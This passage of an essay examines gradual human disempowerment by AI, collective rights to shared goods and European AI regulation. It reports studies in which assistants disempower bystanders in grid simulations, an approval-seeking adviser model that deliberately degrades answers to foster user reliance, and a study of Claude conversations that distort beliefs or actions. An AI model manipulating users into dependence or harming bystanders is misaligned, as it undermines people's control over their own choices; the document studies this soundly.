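The interests of an organisation and the public can also differ. Suppose the court adopts an opaque system, clears its backlog and receives a larger budget, but its judges can no longer explain their decisions. The court has achieved its aims, but the people it judges are worse off. Or suppose a legislature replaces the court with a fairer and faster tribunal. The court no longer exists, but hardly anyone is worse off. In both cases, the harm depends on what happens to the people who rely on the institution.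 Some are litigants whom the court could name, and others would have sued but gave up when they heard how long it would take.

The court may still be the best body to complain on behalf of the people who waited. It keeps the records of who waited and for how long, and it can add up delays too small for any litigant to sue over. It would struggle to bring a claim against the 300 extra people who filed each month, since they broke no duty. It would do better to show its figures to the legislature and ask for more judges.

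## Gradual loss of human influence

When the benefits agency in the earlier example gave its simple cases to an AI system, it lost some of the people who could have noticed the system failing. It also needed fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary people's influence over institutions comes largely from those institutions needing them, and that AI could gradually remove that influence until humanity can no longer direct its own future. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it.

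### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states give most people roughly what they want, despite wars, trafficking and worse. People secure this partly through explicit controls, which are deliberate attempts to steer a system, such as voting or boycotting a company. There are also implicit controls, which arise because a system that runs on human work and thought has to keep enough people alive, trained and willing to take part, whether or not anyone demands it.

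In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century. A café can sell coffee to a bus driver because someone needs her labour and pays her for it. Culture depends on people differently, because customs and ideologies have always needed people to pass them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it therefore tended to die out with them. This limit is weak, since a harmful ideology can kill many people before it fades. The limit would not apply at all to an ideology that AI systems could create and repeat to one another.

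States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials. Even a dictator relies on guards who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues use states that live on oil revenue to show what happens when this dependence weakens, since these states can give their citizens less attention. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because Norway has stayed democratic with a large oil income. However, Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work.

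Citizens' implicit control over a government can weaken while explicit controls, such as voting, stay the same. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a quarter of the workforce stopped working for a year, the government would lose $20 billion, a fifth of its income. A generation later, AI does most of the work. The government collects $300 billion, but only $30 billion from wages, so the same stoppage would cost it $7.5 billion, or 2.5%. Citizens have the same votes and probably better public services, but much less bargaining power.

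### How a loss in one place speeds the others

A firm that hands decisions to AI can overtake rivals that keep people in charge, because AI systems work without rest and each extra copy requires only computing power. Employers also pay social contributions and follow labour rules for their staff, but not for software. Young people who expect machines to take a job stop training for it, which gives employers even more reason to use machines. Early adopters notice only success. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the loss of control may become apparent only later, for example when a company's board overrules its AI systems and the share price collapses.

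Wages may not give much warning either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also spread harm from one system to another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same. Remedies can also move the problem to another system. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe. Giving voters more direct control would restrain the state, but would also expose it to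 beliefs they had absorbed from a manipulated culture.

The outcome could be mild or severe. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder one relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable and may grow richer while their share of the decisions shrinks towards nothing. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities remain marginal within modern states. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain necessities, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

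Most of this argument relies on mechanisms and analogies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted AI progress. This assumption may be wrong because customers without wages buy less, which gives firms less reason to invest in AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect activity that serves AI operations to replace much household demand, but nobody has yet observed such an economy.

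### Who loses, and who is to blame

Each time AI replaces people, those affected can benefit. A patient gets a more accurate diagnosis, shoppers pay lower prices, and a clerk who loses her job may receive a state income larger than her old salary. Any of them could truthfully deny that AI had made them worse off. But each has lost a tiny share of control over matters that affect everyone, and no one could have done much with that share alone. People get used to the loss, and if it takes generations, many of those who suffer from it would never have been born without the change.

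Absolute disempowerment would have many identifiable victims, but they would appear only after strikes, votes and protests had stopped working. Unlike victims of fraud, who can go to court afterwards, they would have no means of regaining their influence, so a regulator who waited for a victim would act too late.

Gradual loss of human influence can be described as a harm to each person, because everyone has an interest in people being able to change course together and loses when people can no longer do so. This is easier to defend than the claim that humanity itself is the victim. Humanity has no organised way of reaching a judgment, so it is not an agent in the sense that List and Pettit think a court can be.

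Finding someone to blame is just as hard. A company can say that its rivals would have automated anyway. A government can say the same about other countries, with some justification. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies could be those whose people have the least influence. There may also be no faulty product to blame, since society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

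How easy it is to find a culprit depends on how people lose influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three routes that Bales distinguished in 2024. AI systems may actively exercise power over people (domination), weaken people's power to get desirable things (incapacitation), or play the key part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Domination at least involves a system whose makers someone could try to hold responsible, while disenfranchisement may involve no wrongful act.

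Some steps in this process can still be wrongful. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some forms of regulation for the sake of future profits. If a lobbying campaign is dishonest, the public can blame the people who approved it, even if nobody is to blame for the replacement of humans by AI as a whole.

### Measuring one person's influence

Comparing a loss of influence with other harms requires some estimate of its size. One measure is empowerment, which Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define as the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world. Mutual information is how much, in bits, one can learn about one thing by finding out another. Suppose a woman in a hallway picks one of four doors at random. If each door leads to a different room, an observer who knows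 her choice knows which of the four rooms she will be in, and her score is two bits. If a robot rearranges the corridors so that two doors lead to one room and two to another, her score falls to one bit. If every door leads to the same room, her score is zero, although she can still choose any door.

Yang and colleagues use the measure to study bystanders, people whom an AI assistant affects but does not serve. In their simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learns to help the user, and its training does not account for its effect on the bystander. The researchers count the assistant as disempowering if the bystander's empowerment over time is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

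Researchers tested four types of assistant, each on 100 random layouts, and trained each type with two different objectives. The most capable type, which could move any box and also freeze the bystander for three steps, had both the highest and the lowest rates of disempowering the bystander. It did so in 96% of layouts when it had learned to infer and serve the user's goals, but in 27% when it had learned to increase the user's empowerment. Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him did not help the user.

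The simulations are tiny, and empowerment is measured only three steps ahead. Oddly, the definition also gives a score of zero to a woman who always takes the same door out of habit, even if all four rooms are open to her, because an observer who already knows her habit learns nothing from her choice.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what a person can lose to an AI system that only gives advice. His index starts with what she could have secured on her own, judged by what she originally wanted, and subtracts what she can secure now that she has the adviser. The advice may already have led her into a worse position, or she may follow it so often that she could no longer guarantee herself a good result if it turned bad. The index then gives credit for an adviser that helps.

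In Oberman's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0, and on her own she always chooses the hard one. If she follows advice 40% of the time, a bad adviser could steer her to the easy task in 40% of rounds, so she can guarantee herself only 0.6 a round, a loss of 0.4. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, it gets a credit of 0.4, which offsets the loss and makes the index zero.

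Reliance can also grow because the adviser encourages it. In Oberman's model, an adviser that seeks approval can give slightly less useful but more engaging answers. This lowers its approval now but raises it later, because people who rely on it rate it more highly. With his numbers, each such answer closes 1% of the gap between a person's present reliance and complete reliance. If reliance never fades and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, its best policy is to encourage reliance for 64 rounds, until advice governs about 47% of the person's choices, and then to answer well. If something regularly resets the person's reliance to zero, encouraging it benefits the adviser when the resets come every 16 rounds, but not when they come every 15.

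Oberman leaves out two losses. The person may forget how to do the task herself, and the adviser may change what she wants.

### What adding up the scores would miss

One way to measure humanity's influence is to add up everyone's scores. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of two people's empowerment, the user's and a bystander's. In the 106 layouts where an ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers gave both people equal weight but acknowledge that whose influence should count for more is an open question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It uses a single score for human agency from 0 to 1, which does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions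 people can still contest.

Adding up individual scores also underestimates influence that people hold only together. Suppose three committee members each vote yes or no at random and the majority decides. Someone who knows one member's vote has a three in four chance of guessing the result, so each member's score is about 0.19 bits. The three scores add up to 0.57 bits, but the three votes together determine the result completely, so their joint score is one bit. With a million voters, each person's score is about 0.0000005 bits and the sum is less than half a bit.

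Suppose AI takes over the government's decisions and votes no longer affect anything. At the same time, household assistants give each of the million people one more bit of control over her own life, such as a choice between two ways of spending the evening instead of one. The sum of their control rises by almost a million bits, although they have lost all control over the government.

Oberman's index has a similar limit, and he describes his guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". Suppose a million people each rely on the same assistant for 1% of their choices and control the other 99%. In a referendum that would otherwise be tied, the assistant can decide about 10,000 votes and put them all on one side, which then wins by roughly 505,000 to 495,000.

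A sum would also not show whether people could recover their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Two countries with the same low score would be in very different positions if only one could still hold an election that changed its government.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

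Evidence from actual use concerns individuals rather than whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The study treats a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In its example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that is not what she believes. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

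A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations in which such distortions could occur. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

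| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened, share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

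The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

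Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it. People who acted on false beliefs mostly kept believing them. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received more approval than average. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, because the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in the assistant.

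The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately. It probably undercounts the harm, since a person who regrets taking advice may never go back to tell the assistant. But it has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have held the same beliefs, or sent an equally regrettable message, after talking to a friend.

It is also only indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment. A person with accurate beliefs who acts on their own values still loses influence if nobody needs their work. Sharma and colleagues suggest one connection, which is that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone. If the work done with AI reflects human values less faithfully, so will a growing share of what the economy and culture produce.

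### If AI looked after people well

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shares people's aims, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might handle hard problems better. 80,000 Hours also accepts that some futures could look like a utopia, in which people flourish while benevolent AI systems make the important decisions. People's total well-being might rise throughout, so measuring it might not show any loss.

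In Oberman's example, when the adviser always recommends the hard task, the credit for its help cancels the lost guarantee, and the index is zero. Anyone who cares only about results will accept that answer. Others will object that the person now depends on the adviser's continuing goodwill, and will want to count the lost guarantee separately, which comes close to treating domination as a harm in itself.

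Whether AI would look after people also depends on whose aims it shares. A system that faithfully serves a company or a ministry pursues that institution's aims. If the institution no longer needs people, obedient AI makes it better at ignoring them. If a well-aligned system would return control whenever people asked for it, as one could argue, then people would still have the influence that matters most.

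Owning shares in AI companies may offer less protection than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The online critique also suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge, and offers a guess that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Responding in time is most plausible in the economy, where statisticians already publish labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues propose further indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the complexity of legislation. Good indicators would help, but they would not reduce the value that people give up by restricting AI. That value grows as AI becomes more useful, and so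 does the incentive to evade the restrictions.

### Choosing to delegate

People often hand over decisions without losing control of their lives. A man who lets an AI system manage his savings so that he can spend his days painting is doing what he wants. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not in itself disempowering, and they don't think people are disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation.

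Delegation, unlike dependence, lets a person take the decision back. Oberman describes a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she cannot work out the route alone, although she never decided to depend on the assistant. She could relearn it in a few days, but a country without experienced judges would need years to train new ones, and a firm whose rivals all use AI might not survive trying to do without it.

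Some delegation also affects people who had no say in it, such as a generation that grows up with courts its parents handed over to AI systems. Smuha's egocentrism problem applies here too, because a person can give up her own share of control but not her neighbour's or her children's.

Users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which can support either side. People may have a lasting desire to defer, as Sharma and colleagues allow, or they may only find agreement and ready-made answers pleasant at the time. In the same data, users gave much lower ratings than average to conversations with signs that they had acted against their own values, which suggests that people do mind disempowerment when they notice it.

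### Influence was never equal

Slaves, colonised peoples and most women for most of history had very little say over the states that ruled them, so talk of humanity losing control can misleadingly suggest that humanity once had it. A garment worker in a dictatorship today may wonder what influence she has to lose. Kulveit and colleagues agree that societies have confiscated property, revoked rights and committed genocide while depending entirely on human labour.

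They reply that dependence on people still limited rulers, who needed somebody to harvest crops, collect taxes and carry weapons. Regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The need for educated workers also helped push South Korea and Taiwan from autocracy to democracy within about two generations. The garment worker can therefore still lose the possibility that her government will one day need her cooperation enough to bargain for it.

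This reply works better for large groups than for small ones. A state can destroy a minority whose work it does not need, and slaves have had little power even when their labour was needed. History supports the claim that populations as a whole have kept some minimum level of influence, but not that each person in them has.

The objection also leads to a different forecast, in which AI removes the limits on a few powerful people rather than on institutions that nobody controls. A ruler with automated police and automated tax revenue could ignore everyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers an extreme concentration of power much more likely than the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The harm would then have an identifiable culprit, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario even the ruler ends up approving advice that he cannot assess. The two scenarios may be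 hard to tell apart at first, because in both a minister signs a law that an AI system drafted.

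## Rights to shared goods and duties owed to the public

The woman wrongly refused a housing benefit can complain that the agency violated her right. If people also had rights to reliable public knowledge, accountable courts and influence over their government, then anyone who let these decline would wrong somebody. Campaigners have extended rights in this way before. In *Can communal goods be human rights?*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1987) described a "new generation" of claims that treat peace, economic development and a healthy environment as human rights. The UN General Assembly had recognised a right to peace in 1984 and a right to development in 1986. *The Case for Solidarity Rights*, a doctoral thesis, reports that scholars have been sceptical of such rights, although the states that promote them have gained influence. Sceptics can ask who holds such a right and who has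 to honour it.

### When one person's interest is too slight

Raz (1988) argues in *The Nature of Rights* that a person has a right if one of her interests is reason enough, other things being equal, to put somebody else under a duty. A woman's interest in not being beaten easily justifies a duty on everyone she meets, but some important interests do not justify duties on others. In *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, Marmor (2001) gives the example of being loved, which matters enormously to people but which they cannot plausibly order others to provide.

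One person's interest in a shared good is usually too small to justify the burden of a duty to provide it. Suppose keeping an archive of programming answers open and up to date would cost AI companies 5 million dollars a year, and a student who uses it gains about 50 dollars a year from it. Her interest is real, but it doesn't justify making the companies spend 5 million dollars for her sake.

Raz's solution is a collective right, which the members of a group hold together but not individually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* lists his three conditions: people's interests must justify the duty, those interests must be ones they have in a public good as members of the group, and no single member's interest may be enough by itself. The entry gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. Their combined interests may oblige the authorities to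 build a network of walkways, though one pedestrian's interest cannot. Similarly, if 100,000 people use the archive as the student does, their combined interest matches its cost.

A group's size therefore affects whether it has a collective right and how much that right weighs, which makes some philosophers uncomfortable. The Encyclopedia defends this with the example of a minority that wants public services in its own language. When others must pay for those services, it seems implausible to ignore how many speakers there are. But the same reasoning gives small groups less protection. If an archive for an obscure programming language were worth 100,000 dollars a year to the language's 2,000 users, they could not demand that anyone spend 5 million on it, even if AI assistants served them badly.

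The right adds protection beyond the sum of the interests, because no individual can waive it by consenting. A user who accepts an assistant's terms of service can give up her own claims, but she cannot give up a right that she holds only jointly with 99,999 other people.

### Goods that nobody can enjoy alone

Marmor separates goods that need many people to produce them from goods that people need one another to enjoy. He calls the second type common goods, and his examples include culture, democracy and the conviviality of a party. Each person can benefit from a public good, such as street lighting, alone and without taking much from anyone else. An archive of answers is a public good, since a student can use it alone. Open political debate is a common good, because it needs people to argue with.

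According to Marmor, Waldron argues that individuals have no rights to common goods. He reasons that an individual has a right to something only when her interest in it, taken on its own, justifies a duty, but a common good has value for the members of a group together, not for each of them separately. Marmor replies that a person can benefit as an individual from something she cannot enjoy alone, as when the conviviality of a party is good for the guests rather than for the party as a group.

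Marmor thinks the real obstacle is moral. People can enjoy a common good only if others share the values behind it, so a right to the good would require others to share those values, a duty that a liberal society should rarely impose. A right to lively public debate, for instance, would require other citizens to care about politics. He allows that people, and more plausibly institutions, may have duties to promote such goods. A legislature can make companies pay for a public forum, or forbid them to fill it with artificial users, without requiring anybody to value it.

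Marmor also accepts an individual right to a fair share of a common good where some principle of distribution applies. Speakers of a minority language could use such a right to object if the state supported debate only in the majority's language. But this right would give nobody grounds to object if public debate declined equally for everyone, which is the kind of loss people fear from AI.

The philosopher Denise Réaume draws a similar line. She argues that each person can have an individual right to clean air, because each breathes separately, and that an industrialist who seriously pollutes a town might violate every resident's right. People also use an archive separately, but an out-of-date archive wastes a little of most users' time, whereas polluted air can make each resident ill. The main obstacle to an individual right to public knowledge is therefore that each person's stake is small.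 An individual right to public debate faces the further obstacle that people would have to take part willingly.

### Groups as holders of rights

There are two ways to understand a right that belongs to a group. The corporate conception, as the Encyclopedia calls it, treats the group as a single holder with its own moral standing, as a university or church might be. Under Raz's collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, and it rests on their standing as individuals.

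Many philosophers who accept the corporate conception require a group to be organised. Peter French contrasts the Red Cross, which has rules, offices and procedures for making decisions, with the people standing at a bus stop. The archive's users are more like the people at the bus stop. Nations are harder to classify, because people think the Poles, for instance, remained one nation through long periods without a state.

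If a nation can hold rights and have interests, it could be the missing victim in the non-identity problem. The country that stopped funding archives and research would have existed under either policy, so it is worse off, even though the people who later suffer would not have existed without that choice. This solution requires believing that a nation can suffer a loss that none of its members suffers. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, denies that groups literally have values or make decisions.

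The collective conception avoids that commitment, but it has problems too. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that individual interests are not enough to justify a genuine group right, and that anyone defending such a right must at some point attribute an irreducible interest to the group as a whole. If so, the archive's users have many small interests but no right. Strictly speaking, joint holders also become a different set whenever somebody joins or leaves. According to the Encyclopedia, this is unimportant in practice as long as the members' interests stay much the same.

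A group of 100,000 strangers cannot decide to sue, settle or waive its right. On Hart's will theory, the group therefore cannot hold the right. Adina Preda, who accepts a similar theory, restricts group rights to organised groups. On Raz's theory, the group still holds the right, but somebody has to act for it.

James Morauta points out that nothing in the logic of rights prevents one member from holding the whole right alone. The Encyclopedia describes a nation in which only one man has a right to the nation's self-government. His compatriots would then be self-governing because *he* was entitled to it. This is possible but plainly unacceptable, because it gives him a claim over their common life that none of them has over his.

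### A right to take part in the decision

Individuals can have a right to take part in decisions about a shared good even if they have no right to the good itself. Raz argues that an old right can justify new duties when circumstances change. His example is the right to political participation. Because modern states have complicated bureaucracies, this right now justifies a duty on governments to publish their plans before they decide and their reasons afterwards. Raz accepted that English law contained no such duty when he wrote, but he thought the moral duty gave Parliament or the courts a reason to create a legal one.

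This gives the resident who never goes to court a definite complaint. If the court adopted its opaque system without telling the public, it ignored her right to take part, even if every judgment is correct. She doesn't need to show that she lost anything, and her neighbours cannot waive the right for her.

A right of this kind is easy to satisfy without protecting the good. A ministry could publish its plan, read the objections and go ahead anyway. The right also applies only when someone makes a public decision. Nobody decided that programmers should stop posting answers, and much of the gradual loss of human influence would come from thousands of private decisions to buy a product.

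Raz offers another way around the problem of slight interests. He thinks a person's right can rest partly on other people's interests, as with journalists' right to protect their sources, which exists largely because the public benefits from it. One could support a litigant's right to an explanation in the same way. She has a large stake and can bring a case, and the public also learns something about the system from each explanation she obtains. This works where someone has a close connection to the shared good, as litigants do to a court, but a website that people have gradually stopped using may have no such person.

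### Who would have to honour the right?

Even a right with a clear holder may be impossible to claim. The philosopher Onora O'Neill holds that people can claim a right only if they can identify who bears the corresponding duties. Everyone has a duty not to torture, so a torture victim knows whom to accuse. But even if a hungry man has a right to adequate food, no particular person owes him a meal until some institution assigns the task, because anyone who could help him might equally well feed somebody else.

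The same would be true of a right to public knowledge. Suppose each of the ten AI companies in the earlier example has a duty to support open archives, and fifty archives need help. Each company chooses three, so at most thirty archives receive money. The student's archive is not one of them, but no company has failed in its duty, so she has nobody to accuse. If every company instead owed a fiftieth of its contribution to each archive, she could accuse any company that didn't pay, but each would owe her archive very little.

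*Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues that O'Neill's version of the objection is too narrow, because claiming a right takes more than knowing who bears the duty. On this view, the objection applies most naturally to abstract rights, whatever their subject. A right to "reliable public knowledge" is very abstract. Even if a law made one company responsible for it, people could not tell whether the company had complied unless a rule specified which subjects it must cover and how current its answers must be.

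Raz's theory suggests a reply to O'Neill. If a right is the reason for a duty, it can exist before anyone has decided who should bear the duty, and it gives the legislature a reason to decide. Both philosophers could agree that the student has no one to sue today. They would disagree about whether a state that never assigns the duty wrongs her, because on O'Neill's view she does not yet have a right that the state could neglect, while on Raz's view she may.

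In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) note that states are often the primary duty-bearers, but that people increasingly apply human rights to companies and their employees too. They recommend human rights as a foundation for AI ethics because many cultures already accept them and because they direct attention to the people harmed instead of the properties of a model. They concede that the language of rights may not express some goods adequately, and they consider respect for human rights necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

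### Scale, scope and whether the harm can be undone

Companies that take human rights seriously often rely on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Principles, which are not binding law, a company should find out how its activities affect people's rights and prevent or reduce the damage. If it cannot deal with everything at once, it should begin with the most severe effects, or with those that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity depends on scale (how grave the effect is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it would be to restore people to a position at least as good as before).

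The decline of open programming answers scores low on scale, because a typical user loses time rather than health or housing. The scope may be very wide, though nobody has counted the people affected. Irremediability is mixed. A government or a company could pay experts to write new answers, but a volunteer community that took fifteen years to form is much harder to recreate.

These scores cannot settle how serious the harm is until we know whether it affects a human right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, but a company that answers people's questions in private does not stop anyone from doing these things. The Declaration also gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement. That right fits the case better, but it would take much more argument to derive from it a duty to keep a website running.

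The three criteria can also give opposite rankings. Suppose one AI system causes an agency to refuse 500 people a benefit they need for rent, and another leads 5 million programmers to lose ten hours each a year because the open answers are out of date. The refusals are worse in scale and the lost hours are worse in scope. The Principles contain no rule for weighing scale against scope. A company could multiply the numbers together, but it would need some other theory to justify ranking harms by a total.

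The number of victims also depends on whether a right is at stake. A programmer might save a hundred hours a year with her AI assistant and lose ten to the decline of the site. If a right is at stake, the hours she saves do not cancel the violation, just as an employer's generosity does not entitle him to open his staff's letters. Otherwise, it is odd to call her a victim, since she saves more time than she loses. The count could therefore be 5 million or close to zero.

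Irremediability is the criterion that best fits gradual harms. It gives weight to a permanent loss even when the loss is tiny for each person, and a population that had lost its influence over the state would have great difficulty regaining it. But the criterion measures loss against each person's own past, so anyone who grows up after the loss, like the younger sister who never knew the old benefits service, has no earlier position to return to.

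### Duties that nobody in particular can claim

A law can impose a duty without giving anyone a corresponding right, as the rule against driving through a red light does at an empty crossing. Raz argues in *Right-Based Moralities* (1986) that rights cannot provide a complete account of morality and that some fundamental duties do not derive from them. He adds that people can be autonomous only if they have acceptable options to choose from, which requires collective goods. If he is right, a legislature can protect a shared good without first finding someone who holds a right to it, though it still needs someone to notice breaches and act on them.

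Smuha uses environmental law as a model for this. A person in one city may not know or care about a factory's pollution, even though it harms people in other countries and people not yet born. European law therefore often tries to prevent the harm rather than wait for that person to sue, and it gives roles to public authorities and to citizens who have not suffered any loss. She proposes the same for AI, and the woman's benefits agency is an example of how this would work.

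Before buying a system, the agency would have to assess its likely effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and publish the assessment for anyone to comment on. If the agency went ahead, the system would have to meet standards for things such as accuracy, bias and record-keeping. The agency would then evaluate it regularly, allow independent audits and publish at least the audit results. Environmental impact assessments work in much the same way, and also let the public take part before a decision is made.

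Smuha also wants an existing or new agency to gather independent information about how AI affects society, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water. This would help with harms that appear slowly and have many sources, which no single assessment can detect. She admits the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but thinks one can break it into parts, as the World Justice Project's index does. Public knowledge may be one of the easier things to measure. Anyone can count the new questions on an open site, and a monitoring body that had done so would have noticed the fall within months.

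Finally, people would have procedural rights that do not depend on personal harm. Smuha takes these from the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty. Anyone could ask public authorities, without giving a reason, for information about the AI systems those authorities use. People could also comment on proposed systems, receive a justification of the decision, and challenge in court a decision that had ignored these requirements. She suggests also applying these rights to private companies that run what is in effect public space, such as large social media platforms, with protection for business secrets.

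Each part of the model addresses an obstacle that stops victims from complaining. Monitoring helps people who do not know that anything has happened, and one person's consent no longer blocks complaints by others. The cost of a lawsuit is harder to overcome. A resident with no loss can sue under this model, but she has even less to gain than a victim would, so campaigning organisations would probably bring most cases. The Aarhus Convention also gives less access than its principle suggests, because it lets countries set criteria for who may challenge a breach of environmental law.

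The model fits public bodies much better than the website. The agency makes its decision on a particular date, and someone can ask it to explain the decision beforehand. An AI company would have to predict that millions of people would change where they ask questions, and the effect would also depend on its rivals. Smuha does not claim that the environmental mechanisms never fail or that the analogy always holds.

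### What European law already covers

Smuha found that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act fell short of her model. Citizens could not complain to the authorities, companies' risk assessments were not public, and the ban on manipulative systems applied only where they caused physical or psychological harm. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a national authority. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, it will also require public bodies to assess how many such systems affect fundamental rights before using them. But the ban on manipulation still depends on significant harm to a person or group. An AI campaign that shifted an election by slightly influencing each of 50,000 voters might not meet that condition.

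Four European instruments mention harm to society in some form, and they bind different parties.

| Instrument | Harms to society that it names | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" | Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models |
| General-purpose AI code of practice (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Companies that choose to sign |
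| Digital Services Act | Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security, among others | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Damage to democratic institutions, judicial independence, access to justice and public debate | States that ratify it |

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is the broadest, and its introductory recitals also include harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which adopts the definition, found 13 categories of such risk in 86 academic works. They include erosion of trust in institutions, concentration of power and possibly irreversible changes to society.

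The code of practice, which the Commission published to help companies comply, has a much narrower emphasis. Signatories are also supposed to look for other risks to society, but the code specifies only the four in the table for every company to assess. None of the four covers falling contributions to public knowledge or overloaded courts. Harmful manipulation comes closest, but it concerns deliberate attempts to distort what people believe or do. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, so it does not cover a society that gradually hands its decisions to obedient systems.

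The definition also requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced ones. A company could argue that programmers' withdrawal from public forums is not specific to such models, since it began with the 2022 version of ChatGPT, which was far weaker than today's systems. A critic could reply that more capable assistants replace more of what people used to ask one another.

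The Digital Services Act is more useful for slow harms because it covers effects on civic discourse even when nothing illegal caused them. Large platforms must assess and reduce foreseeable risks, undergo independent audits and publish reports, and approved researchers can request data. This is close to Smuha's model, since the duties apply without any individual user having to claim them. However, they cover an AI assistant only if it counts as a large platform or search engine, or is part of one.

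The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its convention for signature in 2024. The convention needed five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, to take effect. It names the decline of courts and public debate more directly than the other instruments do, but it lets states choose their measures and gives them considerable freedom over how to regulate private companies. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute prepared while the Council was planning a treaty, shows how assessors might handle such harms. They would first identify the human rights that a system could affect, along with "rights proxies" for democracy and the rule of law. For example, the right to a fair trial could be a proxy for the health of the courts. This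 makes an abstract harm easier to assess, but the original difficulty remains for harms that correspond to nobody's right, because they have no proxy.

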